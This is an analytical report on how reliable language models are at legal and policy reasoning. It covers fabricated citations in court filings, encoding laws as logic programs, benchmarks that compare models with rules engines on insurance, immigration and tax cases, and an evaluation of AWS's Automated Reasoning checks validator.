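Each $m$ is 1 if the field is consistent with the database and 0 if not, so a single mismatch makes $S$ zero and the reference is labeled "fake". If each field of a genuine reference matched 97% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would still reject 14% of genuine references ($1 - 0.97^5$). A paper that first appeared as a preprint and later in a journal could easily fail on venue or year.

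*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) checked suspicious references in 2,950 papers by hand. It counted a reference as invented only if no such work could be found, or if the reference got at least two key details of a similar work wrong. Even by this lenient standard, about 300 papers that reviewers had accepted at computational linguistics conferences contained an invented reference.

### What courts and publishers require

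Courts have mostly held the person who signs a filing responsible for verifying its citations. In *Leiske*, Will held that lawyers can't delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer who signed the brief in that case chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal.

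UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a 2026 change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". That wording explicitly covers the first step, but it is debatable whether it fully covers the fourth. In New York, a court advisory committee opposed both banning AI and requiring disclosure of its use. Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reports that it preferred to rely on the certification that a signature already implies.

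A lawyer's signature on a filing doesn't ensure that anyone checked the citations. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her AI tool was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. She was wrong, and eight filings cited invented authorities.

Judges in Los Angeles have tested Learned Hand, a tool that drafts rulings and compares every sentence with the cited sources. According to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026), its founder says courts in ten states use it, but the report gives no error rates. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, propose that courts also screen incoming documents at or before filing.

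*HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a free program that conference organisers can use to check citations in research papers before review and publication. It runs offline on an ordinary laptop and takes seconds, so money and time are poor reasons to skip this first step. Access is a harder problem for courts. In Canada, even people without a lawyer can look up most decisions in a single free database, CanLII, but it doesn't allow automated agents to search it.

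## Eligibility, insurance and tax rules run as code

Citation checkers can't finish the job alone because deciding whether a court decision supports the sentence that cites it takes judgement. Laws that define who is a citizen or how much tax someone owes leave less to judgement because they list most of the conditions. People were turning such laws into programs long before language models existed.

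### The British Nationality Act as a program

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of the UK's 1981 citizenship law into Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of logical rules. Under their first version of section 1(1), Peter is a British citizen if all of these hold:

1. Peter was born in the UK.
2. His date of birth is on or after the day the Act took effect.
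3. On that date, one of his parents was a British citizen or had settled in the UK.

The program starts from the conclusion and works backwards. For each condition it looks for another rule or a stored fact, and it prompts the user for anything still missing.

Exceptions were harder to encode. Section 1(2) treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as meeting these conditions "unless the contrary is shown". The program therefore treats the baby as a citizen unless it can establish that the baby was born elsewhere or to parents who don't qualify. Adding a new fact can reverse the answer.

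Sergot and colleagues also repeatedly had to revise their earlier rules when they encoded later sections. Section 1(3) covers people who are not citizens under the first two subsections, so the program had to record which subsection made someone a citizen, and when. Under section 47, parents can make a child legitimate by marrying after the birth. A man can therefore become a child's legal father years after the birth, so every rule that mentioned a parent needed a date. A rule based only on section 1(1) would have been wrong for some families.

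The Act also contains vague conditions, such as being of good character. The program assumes that these hold and attaches them to its answer, so it concludes that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". This leaves Peter's character for a person to judge. Sergot and colleagues tested the program on only a limited number of cases and never meant it for real use. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an entry in a research project's catalogue of legal technology, describes it as a proof of concept.

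### An insurance claim with five exceptions

Forty years later, *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads the source text and drafts rules, each linked to the clause behind it. Experts write test cases with known outcomes, and the draft has to pass them before anyone uses it. A solver then applies the rules to each applicant's data. All three authors belong to Aethis, which sells the system and is piloting it with immigration solicitors, so they were testing their own product.

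The study examines exception chains, rules of the form "A is required, unless B applies, unless C overrides B". One example is an invented insurance policy for construction projects, modelled on wording used in the London market. Suppose a design mistake leaves a defective part in a £500 million project, and the contractor damages sound work to reach it. The table shows, step by step, how the policy treats a claim for the damaged sound work.

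| Clause | Result so far |
|---|---|
| The policy never pays to fix the defective part itself | Doesn't apply, since the claim is for sound work |
| It pays for damage that the failure causes to other property | Covered |
| It doesn't pay for damage done only to reach the defect ("access damage") | Not covered |
| On projects of £100 million or more, it pays for access damage after all | Covered |
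| That extension leaves out design defects | Not covered |
| On projects of £500 million or more, the design limit disappears | Covered |

The result changes four times, so anyone who stops one clause early gets the opposite answer. Let $V$ be the project's value in millions of pounds and $D$ the statement that the defect is in the design. If the claim meets the policy's other conditions, the rule for access damage reduces to

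$$\text{covered} \iff V \ge 100 \ \text{and}\ (\text{not } D \ \text{or}\ V \ge 500)$$

A solver evaluates this in under a millisecond. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected the claim at £500 million but accepted it at £800 million. It had apparently followed the chain but misjudged whether "£500 million or more" includes £500 million.

### The 225 scenarios

Simpson and colleagues wrote 225 scenarios in four sets. Two sets, with 99 scenarios in total, cover real requirements for British citizenship, namely the Life in the UK test and knowledge of English. The other two use invented texts, with 58 scenarios on the insurance policy and 68 on a law that certifies spacecraft crews. The models received the full text and the applicant's data in labelled fields.

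The leading models got every citizenship scenario right. Their errors were in the invented texts, which have longer chains of exceptions. Under the spacecraft law, crew need a licence and 500 flight hours. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours on every run, apparently treating the 1,000-hour exemption as dependent on age.

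Opus 4.6 failed seven spacecraft scenarios in March. Simpson and colleagues ran each one ten times and got no correct answer in 70 attempts, so a majority vote would not have helped. When they prompted the model to consider each exemption separately, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now approved 20 applicants who didn't qualify.

The engine scored 225 out of 225, and only a software fault could have lowered that score, because the engine's own rules define the right answers. For the Life in the UK set, a script generated the answer key from a formula under which an applicant qualifies by passing the test, being under 18 or at least 65, or having a medical exemption or a discretionary waiver. The engine then applied the same conditions to the same data.

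The 225 scenarios also don't test rule drafting, because people wrote the rules for this part of the study. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the engine can't guarantee that the rules match the law. One co-author, an immigration solicitor, wrote the citizenship scenarios, but a non-lawyer wrote the insurance ones, and no construction-insurance professional has checked them.

### The gap closes within a month

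In April 2026 the team ran the spacecraft and insurance sets again, with 16 more insurance scenarios.

| Model | Set | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spacecraft | 61 of 68 (89.7%) | 67 of 68 (98.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spacecraft | 62 of 68 (91.2%) | 60 of 68 (88.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Insurance | 56 of 58 (96.6%) | 74 of 74 (100%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Insurance | 46 of 58 (79.3%) | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |

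Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7 also got all 74 insurance scenarios right. The models had kept their names, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a new version, but Simpson and colleagues conclude that the companies' models had changed.

Chance is a poor explanation for Opus 4.6's improvement, because the seven scenarios that started passing had previously failed 70 times out of 70. Sonnet's loss of two scenarios could easily be chance. A change in the test software is harder to rule out. Simpson and colleagues say that the prompt and software stayed the same, but they name different scripts for the original benchmark and the April replication.

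The team's software had also produced misleading results before. An early version of the paper scored GPT-5.3 at 3 out of 11 on the hardest insurance scenarios because the software had cut off some of the model's replies and counted them as errors. The corrected score was 7. Later versions reported that GPT-5.4 also got only 7 of those 11 at low reasoning effort. When the team repeated that test with full logging, the model got all 11 right. No saved script could reproduce the old figure, so the team withdrew the finding. An unannounced change in the models is still the most likely reason for Opus's improvement, but the evidence doesn't prove it.

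The original insurance set no longer separated the engine from the best models, so the team wrote 20 harder scenarios. The engine and GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort got all 20 right. GPT-5.4 at its default setting and Sonnet 4.6 each got 19, and Opus 4.7 got 18. With so few scenarios, even a system with a true accuracy of about 84% could get a perfect score.

All three imperfect configurations failed the same scenario by approving a claim for access damage on a £200 million project, where the failure of the part had not caused the damage. On the authors' reading, such a claim fails at the second clause, before the £100 million extension is considered. The commentary supplied with the policy supports them by describing this gap in cover, but an underwriter's view of the clause would be useful, given that three configurations produced the opposite reading.

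### Nine tasks from an outside benchmark

A fairer test used LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks that other researchers wrote. Here the Aethis pipeline drafted the rules from each task's description, with added guidance from legal practice on some tasks. For each case, Sonnet 4.6 turned the text into yes-or-no facts and the engine applied the rules to them. The models working alone got the benchmark's standard prompts. These are the numbers of correct answers on 949 cases:

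| Tasks | Engine with Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Opus 4.7 alone | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen by the authors (99 cases) | 96 | 75 | 88 | 89 |
| Six drawn at random (850 cases) | 804 | 796 | 791 | 506 |
| All nine (949 cases) | 900 | 871 | 879 | 595 |

On five of the six random tasks, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" far too often, probably because of the worked examples in the standard prompt. On a task about contract clauses, it got 83 of 154 cases right with those examples and 143 without them. The engine got 150. Simpson and colleagues didn't repeat the other tasks without examples, so GPT-5.4's total of 595 is not a reliable measure of its ability.

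Without that column, most of the engine's lead comes from the three tasks that the authors picked because they suited the engine. These tasks combine several conditions. Hearsay, for instance, is an out-of-court statement introduced to prove that what it asserts is true. The authors also refined their guidance on those three tasks while looking at all the test cases, including the ones they later scored. On the six random tasks, where they kept the scored cases separate, the engine led Sonnet and Opus by about one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Most of those tasks involve a single question about a single clause, so a solver has little to combine.

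Researchers with no stake in Aethis's product have found a similar benefit. In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) had eleven models extract the facts needed to decide questions of hearsay, clinical trial eligibility and scientific methods, while a program applied expert-written rules. Overall, this did significantly better than prompting with worked examples. Having the program apply the rules also improved results beyond the gain from a more structured prompt.

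### Will models make the engine unnecessary?

Those who expect models to apply such rules unaided can cite April's scores, which showed that the models' worst failures had largely disappeared in about a month without anyone writing a rule to fix them. On this view, failures on the 20 harder scenarios will soon disappear too, so a company that builds an engine now is spending money unnecessarily.

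Simpson and colleagues reply that the same improvement is a reason against relying on a model. When an insurer tells its regulator that a model is 98% accurate, that figure comes from a test on one date. If the provider can change the model the next day without notice, the insurer no longer knows whether the figure is true, and Sonnet's score shows that accuracy may not always rise. A compiled set of rules gives the same answers from one month to the next.

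This is a strong argument against renting a model that can change while its name stays the same, but a weaker one against language models in general. A company can run a downloadable model on its own computers and never update it, which would also meet the draft Annex 22 requirement for a static model. It can also repeat its tests every night. Those tests would catch a change only in the cases they cover, but the same is true when someone revises a set of rules.

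The engine's stability also depends on tidy input data. In the 225 scenarios, someone had already recorded that the damage was access damage and the defect was in the design. In a real claim, those facts come from letters and engineers' reports, and if a model reads them, its errors and silent changes return at that stage. A model did the reading in the LegalBench runs, and the authors say that on the simple classification tasks the engine's accuracy mostly reflects how well the model read the text.

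A better model can't easily replace the rules engine's record of how it reached a decision. If an insurer refuses a claim, the engine can list the clauses it applied and the values it tested. A model can also write a convincing explanation, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

### Tax: calculating directly or passing facts to a solver

Tax offers better evidence because independent groups have compared the two approaches on the same cases. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used 100 invented households and nine sections of US tax law, which earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguity. An answer counted as right only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar.

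They tested three main arrangements. In the first, the model read the law and calculated the tax itself. In the second, it translated both the law and the household's facts into Prolog, and a solver computed the result. In the third, people had already translated the law, and the model translated only the facts, using five similar worked cases as a guide. If a program failed to run or took more than ten seconds, the system gave no answer. Each cell shows right, wrong and unanswered cases.

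| Model | Calculates the tax itself | Translates law and facts | Translates facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

Law translated into code by hand helped GPT-4.1 greatly and GPT-5 moderately. It didn't help DeepSeek-R1, which often wrote programs that wouldn't run. When GPT-5 also had to translate the law, it got 23 fewer cases right than when it calculated the answers directly. Its errors fell from 24 to 13, mostly because it answered fewer cases. The share of its answers that were right rose only from 76% to 80%.

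A simpler check, with no rules or solver, did nearly as well. Jurayj and colleagues had GPT-5 calculate each tax bill twice and accepted the answer only if the two attempts agreed. That gave 73 right answers, 9 wrong and 18 unanswered. By this count, the hand-translated law produced 13 more right answers but the same number of wrong ones.

The comparison changes if large errors count for more. Jurayj and colleagues estimated what a company would pay if it covered its customers' losses. An overpayment costs the full excess, a substantial underpayment costs a penalty of 20%, and an unanswered case costs $270, the average price of filing a return in the US. The estimated cost per return was $299 when GPT-5 calculated directly, $219 with the two-attempt check and $16 with the hand-translated law. Unanswered cases accounted for about $13.50 of that $16, so the nine wrong answers added little.

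These estimates depend heavily on a few large mistakes, and the margin of error on the $219 is larger than the estimate. GPT-4.1 made one fewer error than GPT-5 with the same hand-translated law but cost $248 per return.

Asking a model to write the rules from scratch for every case has given uneven results elsewhere too. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) collects 6,232 tasks on US taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals, and identifies the hardest. On the hard tax calculations, the best score was 44.4%, by o3 writing Prolog, compared with 33.5% when o3 answered directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better answering directly (41.2%) than writing Prolog (21.9%). On baggage fees, o3 got 90.8% right when it wrote programs using worked examples and 37.8% when it answered directly. Many of the failed programs ran without errors but returned a wrong answer.

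### The newest results: a model writes the tax program once

All of those models are now old. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, October 2026) tested much newer ones on real US federal and state tax forms. These models write the program once and then use it for every taxpayer, as a software company would.

A tax form suits this approach because it is already divided into cells, and the official instructions explain how to compute each one. The model writes one small function per cell. A program runs these functions on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free, human-written tax package, and compares every cell with the expected value. The model then rewrites the function for any cell that differs, for up to 20 rounds. Finally, the researchers freeze the program and run it on new returns from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a set that human experts created to test the company Column Tax's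 commercial tax engine.

The table gives the share of 2025 returns with every cell correct. "General debugging" means the model revised its program using the test results, without being directed to particular cells.

| Model | Alone | Alone, with web search | Program, first draft | After general debugging | After cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
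| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not given | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | not given | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

GPT-6 working alone got 83% of individual cells right but only 38% of whole returns. A cell can depend on a chain of up to 30 earlier ones, so an early error makes many later cells wrong. Cai and colleagues' formula describes this growth of errors, which a program avoids by doing each step of the arithmetic exactly.

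The models alone and the programs may not have been tested on the same returns. Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51 returns, but the 2025 percentages fit 50 returns for the models alone and 40 for the programs. This mismatch can't explain the whole gap in scores, because GPT-6's repaired program would still have scored 80%, well above 66%, if it had failed ten missing returns. On the 2024 forms, where the percentages do fit 51 returns, GPT-6's first draft got every return right.

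GPT-6 wrote the winning program, so these figures are not a defeat for language models. The test compares two ways of using the same model, and any user could ask it to write code. Sutton's followers can fairly say that no specialist had to write the rules by hand, and that drafting improved from 17.5% to 95% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6. But the finished product is still a fixed program, and people wrote both the instructions behind it and the sample returns that exposed its errors.

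### Errors in the rules that models draft

When a language model turns rules into code, errors are easy to catch if they stop the code from running. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model from January 2024 turned short statements of rules into code. One draft called a function that didn't exist, which stopped the program at once. The drafts for three of the four main statements ran and looked plausible but were wrong. In one of them, the check returned true regardless of the facts. These errors were found only while the paper was being prepared.

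Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Han and colleagues used formal proofs to compare Opus 5.5's functions for 50 randomly chosen cells with reference versions. The two versions agreed on every possible input in 43 cells. Opus was wrong in six of the other seven. For instance, its function for a Virginia tax exemption looked for an entry labelled "SpouseDOB", but the label ended in a colon. The function therefore never found the spouse's date of birth and never gave a couple the exemption for a spouse aged 65 or over.

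Six errors in 50 cells is an error rate of 12%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 24%. On the test returns, Opus's repaired programs got about 98% of cells right. Both figures can be true because each return tests a function on only one household, and a return for a couple in their forties would not expose the Virginia error.

The sample returns used for repair leave many such gaps. For the 2025 forms, they exercised 93% of the cells but only 44% of the branches, the alternative paths a function can take for different taxpayers. The final test returns exercised 73% of the branches. GPT-6's perfect score therefore excludes more than a quarter of the branches, which are likely to include the unusual circumstances for which people most need help.

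After cell-by-cell repair, GPT-5.5's program for the 2024 forms still got only 35% of returns right, although 91% of its cells were correct. The main cause was an error in the single line that computes the refund, which made every return with a refund wrong. A mistake in a rare exemption would be harder to notice than one this common, and could persist for years.

Repairs can also make the output worse. On the 2024 forms, general debugging lowered GPT-6's score from 100% to 86% and Opus 5.5's from 92% to 76%, while cell-by-cell repair left both unchanged. Clear error messages make a repair more likely to succeed. Handschuh and colleagues gave a model the same faulty drafts with two kinds of error message. The model's first repair worked in 5 of 10 runs when the message only reported a missing semicolon, and in all 10 when the message included the fix.

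They also planted structural faults in sets of rules, such as a rule that could never apply because earlier ones always took precedence. An ordinary rule-analysis program found every planted fault, however large the set. With 64 rules, models that reviewed the material found the unreachable rule in only two or three of ten attempts. But a structural check can't show whether a dollar limit is right, and neither can a formal proof if the reference version is wrong. In the seventh cell where Han and colleagues found a difference, Opus had followed the tax instructions correctly, while the reference code wrongly gave widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

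## Answers about company policy checked by a logic solver

Insurance and tax programs of that kind decide cases themselves. Many companies instead want a chatbot to answer customers in ordinary sentences, with some assurance that each answer agrees with the written policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a validator for this called Automated Reasoning checks. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) explain how it works and report tests of it, under the name ARc, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. All but one of these researchers work at AWS.

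### From a policy document to a verdict

The first half of ARc runs once for each policy. A program splits the document into passages, and a language model picks out the statements in each passage that can be written as logic and turns them into variables and rules. From a park's price list, for instance, the model creates a true-or-false variable for "low season" and a rule that sets the low-season fee at 75% of the regular one. If a rule is malformed, the program returns the error and the model tries again. The program then combines the rules from all the passages and merges variables that have similar descriptions.

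People can vet the result before anyone uses it. A solver looks for rules that contradict each other, and a simpler check finds variables that no rule uses. Reviewers who don't know logic can read the rules in structured English, which a fixed template produces so that a model can't introduce errors. They can also write test questions with known results. The solver can generate situations that the rules allow, and reviewers can then say whether each one should be possible.

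The second half runs every time the chatbot answers. Language models translate the question and answer into premises, which are the facts of the customer's case, and a conclusion, which is what the answer claims about it. The solver then compares these with the policy's rules and returns one of four results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | Given the rules and premises, the conclusion must be true |
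| Invalid | Given the rules and premises, the conclusion must be false |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |

Only "valid" counts as approval. The fourth result is needed because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Without it, two conflicting refund rules would let the solver "prove" both that a customer was owed a refund and that she wasn't.

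Some answers never get one of these results, because the models can't express them in the policy's variables, the problem is too complex, or the translations disagree.

### The visitor with $35.40

Bayless and colleagues illustrate the process with the pricing rules of an invented park. Regular admission is $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and are sold in blocks of five at $0.60 per credit. Anyone who uses credits can get a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense".

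A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that it isn't enough. Her two best options are these:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash paid at the gate | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9.00 |
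| Tax | $3.25 | $3.2125 |
| Total | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

She can get in with 15 credits, with six cents to spare. The solver returned "satisfiable" and gave one case in which the chatbot's answer is right and one in which it is wrong. Two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, approved the chatbot's answer. Each identified that credits would reduce the discount but disregarded them without calculating the price.

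A chatbot that answered only "yes" would also fail the check. The visitor can't enter if she buys no credits, so "yes" doesn't follow from the premises either. To be valid, the answer would have to mention the credits. Such an answer is more helpful to the visitor, but requiring it means that ARc blocks answers most people would call correct.

The example also depends on what "final expense" means. Bayless and colleagues apply the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If it applied to the full fee of $38.125, the total would be about $35.94 and she wouldn't have enough money, unless the park let her decline the discount, which at 25% saves less than its processing fee. Someone at the park has to choose between these readings, because a solver can't.

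### What "99% soundness" measures

The main test used rules that nobody had vetted and an adapted version of ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents. Many of the answers in ConditionalQA hold only under certain conditions. The team kept 349 correct answers and assembled 173 that should fail the check, mostly by reversing a correct answer or removing a condition it needed.

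The headline result is a "soundness" above 99%. In logic, a sound method never proves anything false. Bayless and colleagues use the word for a different quantity:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{false acceptances}}{\text{all answers checked}}$$

The denominator includes every answer that the validator rejected, so a validator can raise its score by approving fewer answers. The table compares ARc with some of the paper's alternatives and with two hypothetical validators. The judges are three runs of a language model that reads the policy and decides whether the answer is valid. SelfCheckGPT tests whether an answer agrees with other answers a model gives to the same question.

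| Method | Right answers accepted (of 1,047) | Wrong answers accepted (of 519) | Precision | Recall | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 163 | 13 | 92.6% | 15.6% | 99.2% |
| ARc, one translation | 332 | 22 | 93.8% | 31.7% | 98.6% |
| Three judges agree | 304 | 26 | 92.1% | 29.0% | 98.3% |
| Three judges agree, given ARc's rules instead of the document | 259 | 18 | 93.5% | 24.7% | 98.9% |
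| SelfCheckGPT | 746 | 78 | 90.5% | 71.3% | 95.0% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 100% |
| Accept everything | 1,047 | 519 | 66.9% | 100% | 66.9% |

At 99.2% soundness, ARc accepted fewer than one in six correct answers, and 13 of the 176 answers it accepted were wrong, so a customer-service worker who relied on its approvals would be misled about one time in 14. The three judges had almost the same precision and accepted nearly twice as many correct answers. Discarding half of the judges' approvals at random would also bring their soundness to about 99.2%, but the remaining approvals would be no more trustworthy.

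Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If a chatbot is right 99% of the time, a validator that accepts every answer has a soundness of 99%.

ARc's results look better with one translation, where it accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the three judges. By the earlier formula, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 7.5, compared with 5.8 for the judges and 6.2 for ARc with three translations. But judges given ARc's rules reached about 7.1 without a solver, so much of the benefit may come from restating the policy clearly. *VERAFI* (2025), a system for financial questions, similarly puts formal rules in the model's prompt instead of checking its answers against them afterwards.

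These differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. The counts add up to 1,566, exactly three times the 522 questions, so the team apparently pooled three runs. A single difficult question could therefore account for three of the 13 wrong approvals. The judges were also Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now many generations old. Bayless and colleagues expect ARc to improve as models get better at translating, but better models should also make better judges.

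AWS's marketing is harder to reconcile with the table. The launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the paper's test three months later, the strict version detected 15.6% of correct responses, and its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.7%. The launch notice doesn't name the test behind its figure, which may differ from the paper's. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99% figure. A later AWS blog post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits it to "unambiguous translations", which excludes cases where the translations disagree.

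### When caution is worth the price

Bayless and colleagues say the low recall is deliberate. They argue that in regulated work a false approval is far worse than a false rejection, since the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or a person can take over. This principle is reasonable, and we can use the paper's counts to work out when it favours ARc.

Let one human check cost 1 unit and one wrong approval cost $L$ units, and assume that the person catches every error. Accepting an answer saves a check. ARc with three translations therefore saves 176 checks and lets through 13 errors, so using it is better than checking everything by hand only if

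$$13L < 176, \quad \text{or} \quad L < 13.5$$

The version that uses one translation saves 354 checks and lets through 22 errors. The stricter version lets through 9 fewer errors but requires 178 more checks, so it is the better of the two only if $L$ is above 19.8. No value of $L$ meets both this condition and the earlier one. The company would do better with one translation if $L$ is below about 16, and with checking every answer by hand if $L$ is higher.

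The thresholds depend on how often the chatbot is wrong. A third of the answers in the test were wrong by design. If only 5% were wrong and the validator's own error rates stayed the same, over 99% of the strict version's approvals would be right. Manual review would then be a better choice than the strict version only if a wrong approval cost more than 100 times as much as a manual check. But the strict version would never be the cheapest option, however often the chatbot was wrong, because once errors cost enough to make three translations cheaper overall than one, checking every answer by hand would be cheaper still.

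The argument about costs works when approvals are very reliable and rejections are cheap to handle. It is a weak defence of the strict setting on this test, because ARc rejected 89% of all answers, and a company with enough staff to handle those could probably check the other 11% too.

Automatic revision could fix some rejected answers. Using policies from six businesses, the team sent ARc's feedback to a model and asked it to rewrite the answers that had failed. After three rounds, the share that ARc classified as valid rose from 10.8% to 43.9%. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" answers, which the model could fix by adding the missing condition, as it could with the park credits.

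ARc was grading its own revisions there, so the increase doesn't show that the answers were right. On the ConditionalQA questions, up to ten rounds of revision raised approvals from 55 to 123 out of 522. The three judges would have rejected about 53 of those 123, though they also make mistakes.

The most convincing result for ARc comes from 14 questions that human annotators had marked as impossible to answer from the document. After the retries, ARc had approved answers to 1 of the 14, the three judges had approved 9, and three other model-based checkers had approved all 14. The sample is small, but people labelled the questions and the difference is large. A model that keeps retrying will eventually find the gaps in a lenient validator, so a team that plans to retry automatically has more reason to want ARc's strictness than a team that checks each answer once.

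### Vetting an airline's refund policy

The policies in the main test were short and self-contained. To see what people can add when the policy is a real one, the team compared two sets of rules for Ryanair's refund policy, one written by the model and one that a person had revised over several hours. The 62 test cases came from the policy's wording, a language model and three people.

| Rules | Right answers accepted (of 44) | Wrong answers accepted (of 18) | Precision | Recall |
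|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not vetted | 11 | 2 | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| Vetted | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.5% |

Some of the faults that vetting exposed came from exceptions stated far from the rules they modify. The policy begins by denying refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but later grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The model had turned these into two separate rules, neither with an exception. When a test case described a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that left without her, ARc returned "impossible" and listed both rules. The error was in the rules, since the test's answer was correct. Sergot and colleagues had the same trouble with distant exceptions in the British Nationality Act.

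Other problems were in the policy itself. Passengers may get a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy leaves unclear whether those who took the delayed flight can claim one. It also doesn't specify what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. Bayless and colleagues point out that a better model can't settle such questions, because only someone with authority over the policy can decide them.

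The perfect precision after vetting proves much less than it seems to. If the true share of wrong approvals were $e$, the chance of seeing none in 20 would be $(1-e)^{20}$. That chance falls to 5% only when

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 14% of approvals being wrong, which is close to the 2 in 13 (15%) seen without vetting. Showing that fewer than 1% are wrong would take 299 approvals with no errors.

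Even the 14% figure is too favorable, because the person doing the vetting had already used many of the test cases to find faults, and only about a third were held out. If a third of the 20 approvals came from held-out cases, that is about seven approvals, and seven without an error is compatible with an error rate as high as 35%.

The improvement in recall is more believable, because the validator accepted nine more correct answers with the vetted rules, and the faults those rules fixed are easy to understand. The validator still blocked 24 of the 44 correct answers.

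Vetting also gets harder as documents grow. ARc produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. At two minutes a rule, a reviewer would need about 49 hours to read every rule once, without considering how the rules interact.

### Where the model's uncertainty comes back

The solver always gives the same verdict for the same formulas. But language models write those formulas, both when they formalise the policy and when they translate each answer, and a mistake in either step can lead the solver to prove a wrong conclusion. AWS's guidance for customers, *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, recommends checking the translation first when a test fails, because the mathematical step is usually right.

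In one of its examples, a customer writes "2 years" of service, and the model sets a variable measured in months to 2 instead of 24. In another, one translation records an interest rate of 5% as 5 and a second records it as 0.05. The recommended fix is a fuller description of the variable, with an instruction to convert years into months. A language model reads this description as ordinary text, so this part of the validator depends on the model following instructions.

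To guard against translation errors, ARc has three models translate the same answer separately. The solver compares the translations' meanings, so equivalent formulas count as agreement even if they are worded differently. A translation's confidence is the share of the three that support it. If two translations mean that the park visitor can't enter and one means that she can, the first reading scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. The default setting requires 3/3, so ARc would report the translation as ambiguous. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

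Requiring all three translations to agree works well against random slips, but not against a misreading that all three models share or a faulty rule in the policy, since every translation is checked against the same rule. If the 22 wrong approvals with one translation had come from independent slips, the requirement should have removed nearly all of them, but 13 remained. Most of the errors therefore probably came from shared misreadings or bad rules, which a fourth or fifth translation wouldn't fix either. The requirement also eliminated half of the correct approvals, apparently because models often express a correct answer in ways that aren't logically equivalent.

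Other researchers have tried different ways to catch translation errors. *SymDiag* (2026) translates each step of a model's reasoning in two separate ways and treats a large difference between the results as a sign that the translation failed, not the reasoning. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a model only the formal version of a policy rule, has it write out the meaning in English, and compares the result with the original requirement. This could expose a rule that demands "more than 12 months" where the policy requires "at least 12".

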